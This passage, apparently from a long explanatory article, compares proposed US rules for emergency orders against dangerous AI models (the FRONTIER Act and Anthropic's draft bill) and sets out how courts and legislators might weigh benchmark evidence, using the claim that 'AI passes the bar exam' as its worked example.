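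Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse and compared it with emergency powers over workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. He also accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while some AI disasters might be irreversible. He added that under workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards.

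Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without notice in urgent cases. The order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. The department would then have to show the developer the information it had relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings based on current facts. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

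This design reduces the harm from a false alarm by limiting how long it lasts, so it can justify acting on less evidence. Its weak point is the hearing, because the department that issued the order also decides whether the evidence was adequate, and the bill does not define "adequate". Except for constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final.

Under either bill, the government would have to explain itself more than it did when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of heavy AI regulation quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, warned that unexplained export controls "will make companies slow-walk new models". Under the FRONTIER Act, officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency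 order. Officials who gave a different reason, such as foreign spying, might still use export controls.

Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Officials could then choose between proving their case to a sceptical judge and sending another private letter, and would have an obvious reason to prefer the letter.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, and the bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to change its draft.

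### The cost and age of evidence

The five proposals also rely on different parties to pay for testing. Cross-examination works if each side can afford an expert. Developers must be able to afford auditors for certification to work, which is why the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An individual defendant or a small town can rarely commission a test.

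Private companies are also likely to produce too few good tests, as Esposito and Zhang explain. Suppose a new benchmark would cost $10 million to build and be worth $30 million to buyers, regulators and courts together. If its maker can collect only a fifth of that value, it will earn $6 million and lose $4 million, so no company will build it. Benchmarks also keep getting more expensive because harder questions require rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang therefore call for lasting public or quasi-public funding, which would help under any of the five standards.

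The law also changes more slowly than the evidence it depends on. Proposed Rule 707 could not take effect for years, and an appeals court may quote a benchmark long after the tested model is no longer available. The FRONTIER Act handles this best. It would require verifiers to report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Courts could take a simpler approach and ask any party that relies on a score for the test date and model version.

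### "AI passes the bar exam"

The same sentence can need a great deal of proof in one setting and none in another.

| Where someone uses the sentence | What they would need | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint | Other alleged facts that make the legal claim plausible | The judge would assume that it is true, but it would rarely matter, as in Nippon Life's suit |
| A federal expert's testimony | A reliable method, and a conclusion that stays within it | The expert could report one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which Martínez reproduced, but would have to defend the essay grades |
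| Expert testimony under *Frye* | General acceptance of the method | A judge might admit the score as a way of comparing models, but not as a measure of legal skill |
| Judicial notice | A fact beyond reasonable dispute | A judge could notice that OpenAI announced the result in March 2023, but not that AI can practise law |
| The background of an opinion | Nothing | The sentence would go in unless the judge or a clerk checked it |
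| An advertisement for a legal chatbot | Evidence, before publication, about the product on sale | A result for GPT-4 would not be enough for a product that uses another model |
| A committee briefing or a law's findings | Usually nothing | The sentence would go in, as it did in California |

The original sentence omits the model, date and test conditions, and readers can easily take "passes" to mean that AI is ready to work as a lawyer. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a worse early headline, from a Forbes story. According to the story's web address, GPT-4 beat 90 percent of "lawyers trying to pass the bar", but most people trying to pass the bar are not lawyers yet.

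A careful version for a court opinion or committee briefing might read:

In March 2023, researchers reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 297 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every state that used the exam. Two of them graded the written answers, at first knowing that a machine had written them. The result does not show whether GPT-4 could represent a client.

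A writer who needs the ranking should add that Martínez estimates GPT-4 outscored about 62 percent of first-time candidates and 45 to 48 percent of those who passed. A writer with room for only one sentence could use "GPT-4 scored above the pass mark on a simulated bar exam in 2023", which is short enough for a headline.

That version is accurate but old, and a legislator deciding in December 2026 needs to know about current systems. A better sentence for the legislator is "In a March 2026 test by a competing company, three general AI models answered between 88 and 94 percent of 200 multiple-choice bar exam questions correctly." It doesn't claim that the models passed, because the company did not test them on the essays or drafting tasks.
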